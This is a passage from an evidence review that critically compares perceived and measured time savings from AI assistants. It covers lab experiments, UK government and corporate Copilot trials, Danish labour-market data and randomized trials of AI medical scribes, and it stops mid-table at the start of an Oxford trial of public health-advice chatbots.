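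People might need more practice with AI to judge how much time it saves. To test this, the researchers split another 592 people into three groups. One group did two tasks with AI, another did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

People who started with AI chose it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. Starting alone made no significant difference compared with starting with a questionnaire, so the gap came from people using AI more after being made to use it. Some of this may have been inertia, as one participant chose AI because they were "already using the chatbot". Because they were told to use AI at the start, participants may also have thought the researchers expected it.

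Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that the later tasks were faster to do alone. Both groups tended to agree, but the group that had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Easy tasks took less time without AI on average, so that group's beliefs had become less accurate.

This is a small shift on a single question, and participants gave no estimates in seconds. The question also came after the last two tasks, by which time more of the people who had started with AI had chosen it again, and some may have been justifying that choice. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a little practice corrects the error, at least within one session.

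Two tasks might teach people so little because they saw no timer and did each task only once, so they had no unaided version to compare it with. Even people who receive explicit feedback often don't change their stated beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people learned after every trial whether an AI had been right, then estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate did not change. Some may have changed their minds too slightly to adjust the number, and they were estimating the AI's accuracy, not how much time it saved.

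Longer experience doesn't seem to help much either. In Yu and colleagues' companion experiment, how often people used AI did not predict how much time they expected it to save. But use can sometimes improve judgment. It did to some extent in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, where participants could see the quality of the model's output.

### Replication, and longer tasks

The companion experiment, with 1,237 participants and a partly different set of 24 tasks, is the closest thing to a replication. People expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but it made no significant difference overall. It did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, where the main study also found a time saving.

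On one task, which asked participants to build a logical argument on a given pattern, they expected AI to save more than two minutes. They took almost two minutes longer with it, because GPT-4o tended to give long, abstract answers that they struggled to follow. One participant asked it to use simpler terms. A better model might avoid this problem, but it would not make the prompt any quicker to write.

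These two experiments agree, which is reassuring, but the same team ran both with the same model. No other team seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique.

Both experiments also compare average predictions with average results, mostly from different people, because anyone who repeated a task would do it faster the second time. An average error of 48 seconds could mean that nearly everyone was somewhat too optimistic, or that a minority was far too optimistic. The companion experiment suggests that people are also poor at telling which tasks AI speeds up. Participants predicted that AI would speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but it clearly did so on only three, although with about 68 people per group on each task, the researchers could have missed small savings.

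All these predictions came before the work, so they don't show what the same people would have said afterwards. METR's programmers still overestimated AI's benefit after weeks of work, but their tasks were very different.

The finding of small savings also doesn't apply to longer tasks. All 24 tasks in the main study take less than five minutes without AI, so a minute spent prompting and reading uses up much of the possible gain. On a two-hour task, the same minute would hardly matter. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, found that AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing. In one experiment, law students took 22% less time on average. Some of the speed in such experiments comes from submitting the AI's text with little or no editing, which may be less acceptable in a real job.

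The benefit also depends on what people would do without AI. They can do a simple sum in a moment, but choosing a product may take a long search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who researched products with an AI search tool finished faster than those who used an ordinary search engine. Their decisions were about as accurate when the AI's information was reliable, but they relied too much on the AI when its information was wrong.

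Records of home internet use point to much larger savings. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing data from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as education and job searches. From this they infer that ChatGPT made those tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, which would cut an hour of such tasks to between 22 and 34 minutes.

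These savings are compatible with the time lost on simple sums, because one question to a chatbot can replace visits to several websites. But Blank and colleagues could not see how much the households got done. They derived the gain from an economic model of how people divide their time, which is much less direct than timing the tasks.

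## Office assistants in government and companies

Office work mixes quick questions with documents that take days, so a manager can't learn much about it from the programming trials or the experiments on everyday tasks. To study office work directly, the UK government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organizations licenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024. This AI assistant is built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other Microsoft programs, where it summarizes email threads and meetings, drafts text and searches an organization's files. It is a different product from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

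### Where the 26 minutes came from

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) is best known for its finding that Copilot saved staff 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the three-month trial. It asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour" as options. The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third put theirs above half an hour.

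Although it was called an experiment, the study had no comparison group. Each person had to imagine how long a whole day of mixed tasks would have taken without Copilot.

About 36% of license holders answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Usage records showed that around 20% of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, while only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. These measures cover different periods, but the survey seems to have missed many people who had little use for the tool. On the extreme assumption that everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average saving for all license holders would be about 9 minutes. Counting the top range as 60 minutes also lowers the average if some people saved more than an hour.

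The Government Digital Service noted that the savings were self-reported and that it could not establish how people had spent the time. These cautions became less prominent as the figure spread. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) called the trial a landmark experiment with a "robust methodology". Microsoft, which sells Copilot, announced that the trial had found a saving of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year, a yearly figure that assumes the same saving on every working day.

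### Diaries and observed tasks

One of the 12 organizations, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licenses to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked all of them to keep a diary for one week in November, and 300 people returned a usable one. For each task they had done with Copilot, they recorded how long it took and how long they would have expected it to take without Copilot.

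About 72% of the diarists were satisfied or very satisfied, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and most of the others left the question blank. Randomly chosen staff were about as satisfied as volunteers, so volunteers' enthusiasm doesn't explain the high satisfaction, although only about 54 of the diaries came from the randomly chosen staff.

The department then adjusted the time savings in a way that the cross-government survey had not. If people didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time they had spent as a loss. Suppose an employee makes an illustration in 30 minutes with Copilot and thinks it would have taken 90 without it. The unadjusted figure is a saving of an hour. But if she wouldn't have made the illustration without Copilot, the adjusted figure is a loss of half an hour.

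| Task | Hours saved per task, unadjusted | Hours saved per task, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
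| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment hardly changes the saving from drafting, because people mostly drafted documents they had to write anyway and used the result. Image generation goes from a large saving to a loss. When each kind of task is weighted by how often people recorded it, the rough total saving per diarist for the week falls from four and a half hours to two. The adjustment undervalues extra tasks, which usually have some value, so the true figure may lie in between if the diarists' estimates were right.

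Two hours a week is about 24 minutes per working day, close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey. This agreement is limited evidence that the figures are accurate, because both depend on staff guessing how long work would have taken without Copilot, and in both cases only about a third of license holders answered.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do fictional work tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy and quality, from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

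| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users summarized reports better and in less than a third of the time. Their emails were a little better and took about as long. They were slower and less accurate in Excel. Their slides were much less accurate, perhaps partly because the slides presented the results of the Excel task. But they finished the slides almost eight minutes sooner, so measuring only time would have made the slides look like a success.

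Each average here comes from two or three people, and the staff without Copilot were colleagues suggested by participants. One person who was good at Excel could account for the difference in that row. The Department for Business and Trade advised caution for this reason, but it also concluded that the sessions broadly matched the diaries and that bias in the diaries was therefore small. That conclusion is too strong, because the diaries showed a saving of over half an hour for data analysis even after adjustment, while the observed users took longer and did worse. Eleven people are too few to show whether the bias is small or large.

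The department found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Six colleagues without Copilot licenses, interviewed as a control group, had noticed no improvement in those who had them. The department could have missed a moderate gain, because productivity was not one of the evaluation's key aims and it collected little data on the subject. Staff also spent some of the saved time on training or lunchtime walks, which may be good for them without adding to output.

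Average time savings also don't show how much particular people benefit. Neurodivergent staff were more likely to recommend Copilot, and one user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability could attend meetings without worrying about missing something. The statistical evidence for the difference in recommendations is modest, because the department ran dozens of such tests and a few would look significant by chance. The individual accounts are still plausible, and a department might reasonably buy licenses for these users even if the average employee saves little time.

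### Adding a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions, another participant in the cross-government trial, did survey staff without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 license holders with 2,535 other employees. The department had given out the licenses first come, first served, often on the suggestion of a manager or colleague.

When the department asked users directly, 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Averaging these answers with the Government Digital Service's method gives about 37 minutes. The department also asked staff with and without Copilot how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. This was a better question because nobody had to imagine working under other conditions. After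 adjusting for differences between the groups, such as grade, age, job and interest in AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

The 19 minutes appears to be the average of the estimates for the eight tasks rather than a daily total, so it isn't a more cautious version of the users' own estimate. The task estimates range from 9 minutes a day for summarizing meetings to 26 for finding information. They add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day, and few users claimed to save anything like that much. It is more likely that the two groups differed in ways unrelated to Copilot. The estimate for scheduling meetings also suggests this, because it shows a saving of 19 minutes a day, while diarists at the Department for Business and Trade lost more time on scheduling than on any other task.

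The estimated time saving also depends heavily on one adjustment. It was between 10 and 12 minutes before the Department for Work and Pensions adjusted for people's interest in AI, and 19 minutes after. The department argues that AI enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. That is possible, but users had been using Copilot for months when they were asked to recall how interested they had been before they got it. If liking the tool made them remember more initial interest than they had, the adjustment would distort the comparison. The department acknowledges this problem and the lack of any measurements from before the trial.

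### Email, meetings and documents in 66 firms

Telemetry avoids these difficulties with memory. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of Copilot that Microsoft and 66 large firms ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers received a license. Microsoft's software recorded what all of them did in Outlook, Teams and Word, but not what they wrote, for some months before the licenses were assigned and six months after. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result.

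The average worker had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a license cut this by 1.3 hours, or about 16 minutes per working day. Workers replied to about as many email threads as before, and no more slowly, so they seem to have done the same amount of email work in less time. They also spent less time on email outside working hours.

Dillon and colleagues give a larger figure, 3.6 hours saved a week, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. They took the average effect of the license and attributed all of it to the additional regular users, which avoids the selection effect of comparing regular users with everyone else. An average saving of 1.3 hours comes to 130 hours per 100 license holders. The licenses produced roughly 36 additional regular users per 100, so each is credited with 3.6 hours. That figure is too high if occasional users also saved time. In a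 later version, Dillon and colleagues report two hours a week for the 80% of license holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial.

The way the software measures email time may also inflate the saving. It counts email as one continuous session until 15 minutes pass without the user opening another message. Someone who opens one email every ten minutes all morning is therefore recorded as spending the whole morning on email. If she read the same emails in a single half-hour block, her recorded time would fall by hours, even though she spent just as long reading. Workers with Copilot did group their email into fewer sessions, which is probably good for their concentration but doesn't mean they got through email faster. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports a reduction of only half an hour a week in time spent reading email.

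Meetings didn't get shorter, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Time in meetings rose significantly in as many firms as it fell. Staff may still have valued Copilot there, because they could listen instead of taking notes if they knew it would summarize the meeting. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that some of the gain may have gone into holding more discussions live. Dillon and colleagues favor the explanation that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The typical license holder had only one close coworker who also had Copilot.

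Workers did not finish more documents or spend less time in Word. Documents with several contributors took about 14% less time from creation to completion when the main editor had a license, but documents with a single author did not. That time includes nights and weekends, so the difference doesn't show how much work anyone saved.

The trial partly supports staff's impressions. Saving two hours a week on email works out to about 24 minutes per working day, which again is close to what civil servants reported. But email is only one part of the job, and some of the saved time may have gone into checking Copilot's work in other programs. Dillon and colleagues also compared records with other records, not with what workers believed, so their results don't measure the gap between perceived and actual savings. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that users imagined the whole benefit.

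License holders used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Their employer predicted their use better than the kind of work they had been doing. A manager should therefore be careful about applying the average saving to her own staff, and should check what a supplier means by an active user. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 64% of license holders used Copilot in a given week but only 30% on a given working day. The rate of around 80% in the cross-government trial counts anyone who used it at least once in 30 days.

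### Why pay and hours may not move

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours, where one might expect time savings this large to show up if staff across an economy were making them. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily, those who said they saved more than an hour a day, or those whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training.

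A simpler comparison would have made chatbots appear to raise earnings. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap did not grow afterwards. This is a selection effect, and a company that compares the performance of its AI users with everyone else's could easily mistake it for a benefit of AI.

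The flat pay and hours still don't prove that nobody saved time, since most users moved on to other tasks and pay depends on how much of the gain employers pass on. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard estimated an average time saving of 3%. The study would have detected the pay rise of about 3% that would follow if employers passed on all of that saving, but not the 0.6% rise if they passed on a fifth. An hour a day is about 14% of a Danish working day of 7.4 hours, but pay would rise by only 1.4% if employers passed on a tenth of that.

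Rigid pay scales can't be the whole reason. The researchers found no effect on pay among teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreements, but also none among software developers and marketers, who negotiate individually. Workers might also accept the same pay because chatbots make the job more pleasant.

Workers could also be wrong about the time they save. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this, and cite METR's first trial, but doubt that it explains everything because workers recognize that their pay hasn't changed. Among chatbot users, 97.7% said that AI had not affected their earnings. This is a weak argument, because workers who are right about their pay could still be badly wrong about the time they save. They can check their pay on a payslip, but they can't look up how long yesterday's report would have taken without AI.

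Chatbot users did become more likely than non-users to move to a new occupation, the one outcome in the records that changed. Earnings for those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other Danish workers, but too few people moved to raise average earnings. Their raises don't show what chatbots are worth, since people who change occupation often do so for better pay. But the finding does show that the study's method can detect a change.

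### Who reports savings, and who has a reason to

In the UK trial, staff in the upper-middle grades reported the largest savings, over 29 minutes a day. Professions less familiar with AI reported smaller savings, and the least satisfied professions also reported saving the least time. The Government Digital Service concludes that training and support matter. That may be right, but people who like a tool may also give higher estimates of the time it saves.

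Chatbot use at work in Denmark depends heavily on the employer. Where the employer did not promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where it offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training, the figures were 93% and 28%, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that encouragement should bring in people with less to gain, which would lower the average benefit among users. But users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits. The obvious explanation is that employer support helps people get more out of the tool, but people who know their employer wants AI to succeed may also be inclined to report that it has.

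Who sent the survey matters. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited the Danish workers, so they had little to gain from pleasing their managers. The British civil servants were answering their own employer about a tool it could take away. In a February survey at the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% of users said they were extremely interested in keeping their Copilot license beyond the end of March. The same survey asked how much time they saved, so users who wanted to keep Copilot had a good reason not to answer "none". The department lists the wish to keep access among the factors that may have influenced the answers.

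Pressure from above can be more explicit. Shopify, an online commerce company, has told its staff it expects them to use AI as a matter of course. An employee there might hesitate to report that it doesn't help. This is a guess, because pressure to use a tool is not the same as pressure to exaggerate its benefits, and none of these studies measured exaggeration. By contrast, colleagues at the Department for Business and Trade discouraged some participants from using Copilot, and those participants might understate how much it helps them.

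Firms perceive less benefit from AI assistants than individual workers do. Humlum and Vestergaard cite *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which found that companies had widely adopted generative AI but perceived little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Staff and management could both be right. If employees spend the time they save on improving documents that were already good enough, they will notice the saving, but it won't appear in the company's accounts. Management's view is also an opinion, though, usually from someone further from the work, so it shouldn't automatically overrule the staff's.

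### Work passed to colleagues

Staff also can't report the extra work that falls on other people, such as the longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found in software firms. Suppose an employee saves 20 minutes by having Copilot draft a briefing, and three colleagues then each spend 10 extra minutes working out what it means and correcting it. She truthfully reports saving 20 minutes, even though the office as a whole has lost 10 minutes.

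For office work, the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from self-reports. In the Danish survey, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot said AI had created new work for them. The share was 10% among teachers, largely because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. This work is different from repairing a colleague's poor draft, which the survey did not count separately. Among the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, which probably includes some people checking their own drafts.

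Some Copilot users said that checking its output added work. One person at the Department for Work and Pensions had to check whether Copilot's results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the task by hand from the start. In the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade, people reported that checking took longer than usual for about 30% of presentations, but less time in 51% of the entries about emails.

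Assistants can also reduce work for colleagues. Another user at the Department for Work and Pensions needed to ask colleagues for help less often, and thought this had saved the colleagues time too. They might agree, but the department didn't ask them whether they had saved time.

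## Note-taking assistants for doctors

The physician Paul Lukac says in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients. Ambient scribes are AI assistants that take over part of the writing. The doctor asks the patient's permission and records the visit, usually on a phone. Software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns it into a draft note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft. This review by the doctor is the main safeguard against errors, and patients who ask a chatbot directly don't have it.

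Medical record systems log how long doctors spend on notes, so researchers can compare how long doctors feel they spend with the logged time for the same doctors. Apart from saving time, many hospitals want scribes to reduce burnout, which the studies below measure mainly as exhaustion and detachment from work. A doctor's own report may be the best available evidence of burnout.

### The randomized trials

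The journal NEJM AI published two trials in 2025. The one led by Lukac, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA to three groups of roughly equal size. One group was given Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another was given Nabla, and the third carried on as usual. The trial lasted two months.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the other trial, at the University of Wisconsin. Its 66 clinicians were mostly physicians, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All of them got a scribe called Abridge during the 24-week trial, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13. Those still waiting served as the comparison group.

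| | UCLA, Nabla | UCLA, DAX Copilot | Wisconsin, Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the scribe | 29.5% of visits | 33.5% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| Logged time in notes | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |
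| Task load, 0–400 | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | |
| Errors in drafts | Doctors noticed significant errors "occasionally" | Doctors noticed significant errors "occasionally" | Average accuracy score 4.44 out of 5 |

The UCLA control group shows why a hospital shouldn't only compare note times before and after it buys a scribe. Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla probably accounts for only about 23 seconds. Those 23 seconds are an average over all notes, including the 70% of visits where doctors with access to Nabla didn't use it. If the whole saving came from the other 30%, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each of those visits.

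The Wisconsin trial also measured work outside working hours, which Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports fell by 30 minutes. This result depended on a few extreme values, which Afshar and Baumann trace to the way they converted the logs to a standard eight-hour day. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and the confidence interval reached zero. A similar check changed the saving in note time much less, leaving it at about 20 minutes. But UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* announced that the scribe had cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, which appears to be the uncorrected figure for after-hours work.

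Two trials from 2026 compared scribes with each other, so they can't show how much a scribe helps compared with no scribe. METR's comparison of two AI models has the same limitation. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) tested two products at Duke University. According to the health technology site HIStalk, the trial involved 160 clinicians, the researchers analyzed surveys from 136 of them, and one product did notably better on satisfaction and note time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists the other trial, which was much smaller, with 18 participants completing periods with both DAX Copilot and Abridge.

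### Perceived and logged time

The main results of the UCLA and Wisconsin trials don't include doctors' estimates of the minutes they saved, so they can't show a gap between perceived and actual time savings. Two studies without random assignment offer more direct evidence because they include both clinicians' answers about time and data from the logs.

| Study | What clinicians reported | What the system logged |
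|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco | 86.5% said documentation took less time | Documentation fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour |
| Hawaii Pacific Health | The share working 8 or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 32% to 8% | After-hours work fell from 27 to 24 minutes a day among frequent users, which could be chance |

The San Francisco study, *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), followed 310 doctors who had chosen to use a scribe, 252 of whom answered a survey. As a group, they were right that their notes took less time, but the study had no control group, so some of the five-minute drop may have had other causes. Individual answers were much less informative, with no significant association between the time a doctor felt the scribe saved and the change in that doctor's logged time.

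According to the study's model, a doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly decreases" it. For a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly all of the average doctor's documentation time, the chance was 42.5%. If a hospital had equal numbers of both, a doctor who gave this answer would have a 58% chance of having saved the time, only slightly higher than the 50% chance for a doctor picked at random.

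The study may have missed a modest association, because its confidence interval does not rule one out and the survey offered only broad categories. "Significantly" may also mean five minutes to one doctor and fifteen to another. The researchers suggest that some doctors felt they had saved time because they no longer had to remember the whole conversation until they could write it down.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) studied 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used Abridge. Their logged time on notes fell by about 14 minutes a day. The clinicians' answers implied that many of them had gained hours every week outside clinic, but no such gain appears in the logs.

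This comparison is rough because the survey covered all 79 clinicians, while the logs covered only the 45 who used Abridge for at least 60% of their notes. Even before anyone had a scribe, the survey answers implied an average of at least 3.4 hours of work a week outside clinic, while the logs for the frequent users came to about 2.3 hours over five days. The clinicians may have overstated their after-hours work all along, in which case they could easily have overstated the reduction too.

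### When the doctor's report is the outcome

Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe because its doctors are exhausted. The hospital can use logs to check whether a doctor spent 20 minutes less on her notes, but it has to ask her whether she went home less tired. Her answer is a report of the outcome itself, whereas in the programming trials, feeling faster was a proxy for time that a clock could measure.

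The best defense of felt usefulness is that a tool can help doctors without saving them much time, and the UCLA results support it. DAX Copilot did not clearly save doctors time, yet their exhaustion and task load improved at least as much as those of doctors using Nabla. A hospital that looked only at the logs would have rejected DAX Copilot and missed the benefit it wanted. A study of more than 1,800 scribe users at several institutions found modest time savings. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, the physician Rebecca Mishuris says that these savings probably don't fully explain the changes in burnout.

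A doctor's report of how exhausted she feels while using an AI scribe doesn't show how she would have felt without it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no control group, so a quieter month could explain part of the drop. In Hawaii, clinicians rated note-writing as far less mentally demanding, but burnout fell only from 59.5% to 50.6%, which could be due to chance in a group of that size.

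*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled studies of scribes and burnout and calculated the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. That range included zero effect, so a hospital can't count on repeating Wisconsin's result.

The two NEJM AI trials had control groups, but doctors knew whether they had a scribe. The participants also cared whether they got one. UCLA recruited through referrals from leadership and emails to departments, and Wisconsin accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology. Doctors who got a scribe may have answered more positively because they had what they wanted, and those left waiting may have answered more negatively. Either would make the scribe look better. Logged time is less exposed to this problem because optimism alone doesn't reduce the time a doctor spends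 on notes.

A doctor who expects to feel less tired may become less tired, or she may feel the same and only answer the questionnaire more favorably. The hospital gets some of what it paid for in the first case and nothing in the second, but the score is the same in both. Kosch and colleagues' placebo experiments suggest that expectations sometimes raise people's ratings of their own performance, but those experiments lasted minutes and didn't measure exhaustion.

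The trials were also short. Two months at UCLA gave doctors time to learn the software, but the novelty may not have worn off. The Wisconsin results are more reassuring because the improvement showed no sign of fading, though the last group to get access had it for only about 12 weeks. Afshar and Baumann point out that the supplier can change the product at any time without notice, so a hospital can't assume that next year it will still have the scribe it tested.

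Relief may also depend on how the hospital uses any time saved. In San Francisco, doctors who used the scribe didn't have to see more patients. The researchers warn that adding appointments could cancel out the gain in well-being, and a hospital under pressure to recover the cost of the licenses might add them.

Hospitals also worry about burnout because exhausted doctors resign and make mistakes. If a hospital buys a scribe to keep its staff, resignations are the outcome and the burnout score is again a proxy. In Wisconsin, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. This is weak evidence of how many would leave, because the sample was small and the clinicians were only saying what they might do.

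### Savings and benefits to patients

A hospital can recover the cost of a scribe through time savings only if doctors use the saved time for more billable work; their relief alone doesn't bring in revenue. The San Francisco survey couldn't be used to identify which doctors had time to spare. Doctors who had previously been slow at documentation accounted for most of the time saved there.

UW Health did save money in another way. The number of its clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The hospital could see this saving in its accounts without surveying the doctors.

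Doctors can also spend more time on notes when an AI assistant replaces a human scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that doctors in one emergency department spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with Abridge, against 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The study didn't assign scribes at random, so the cases may have differed. Still, a doctor who used to type her own notes and one who had a human scribe could give opposite but accurate accounts of the same product.

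Doctors' impressions are also weak evidence that patients benefit. In Hawaii, clinicians' average rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of clinicians who used the assistant frequently, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully went from 92.6% to 93.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. That share was already so high that patients may have noticed an improvement it didn't reflect. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part. These findings don't show whether patients' health improved.

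### Errors in the notes

Doctors see every draft, but they are better placed to catch wrong information than missing information. They can spot a wrong dose on the screen fairly easily, but to notice a missing allergy, they have to remember that the patient mentioned one. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) makes this argument and cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences, which found that omissions were also more common than invented content (3.45% versus 1.47%).

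This weakens the reassuring figures from the trials and pilots. At UCLA, the information on errors came from surveys of the doctors, who mostly noticed omissions and wrong pronouns and reported one mild safety event. In Hawaii, clinicians rated 87% of 494 notes as good for accuracy, but they were grading drafts they had just checked themselves. Wisconsin scored 7,966 notes, apparently with a language model as the judge. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that the scoring used transcripts as the reference, which is a better check than memory.

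*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors more aggressively. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Other model runs then tried to refute each candidate error. In the end, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that survived. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note contained a physical examination describing the patient's rash. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the surviving errors and agreed that all 12 were errors.

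The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error, and it does not measure harm. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, would have prevented some invented names and dates. Doctors would have corrected some of the other errors before signing the notes, but the study did not measure how many.

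Notes written by people contain errors too. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a study in which 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes lower than notes from 18 human note-takers on five standardized cases. Five cases are not many, and the study probably compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, summarizes a review of 52 studies of ambient scribes, which found that clinicians were consistently satisfied but researchers had rarely audited the notes.

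## Health advice for the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache at home has no doctor to check the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Some people want health services to use chatbots as patients' first point of contact. Bean and colleagues ran a randomized trial, led from the University of Oxford, to find out whether the public would benefit.

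### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online, in groups that resembled the national population. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based this choice on.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they normally would at home. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

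Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant who named at least one condition on that list was marked correct, even if their other guesses were wrong. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
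|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
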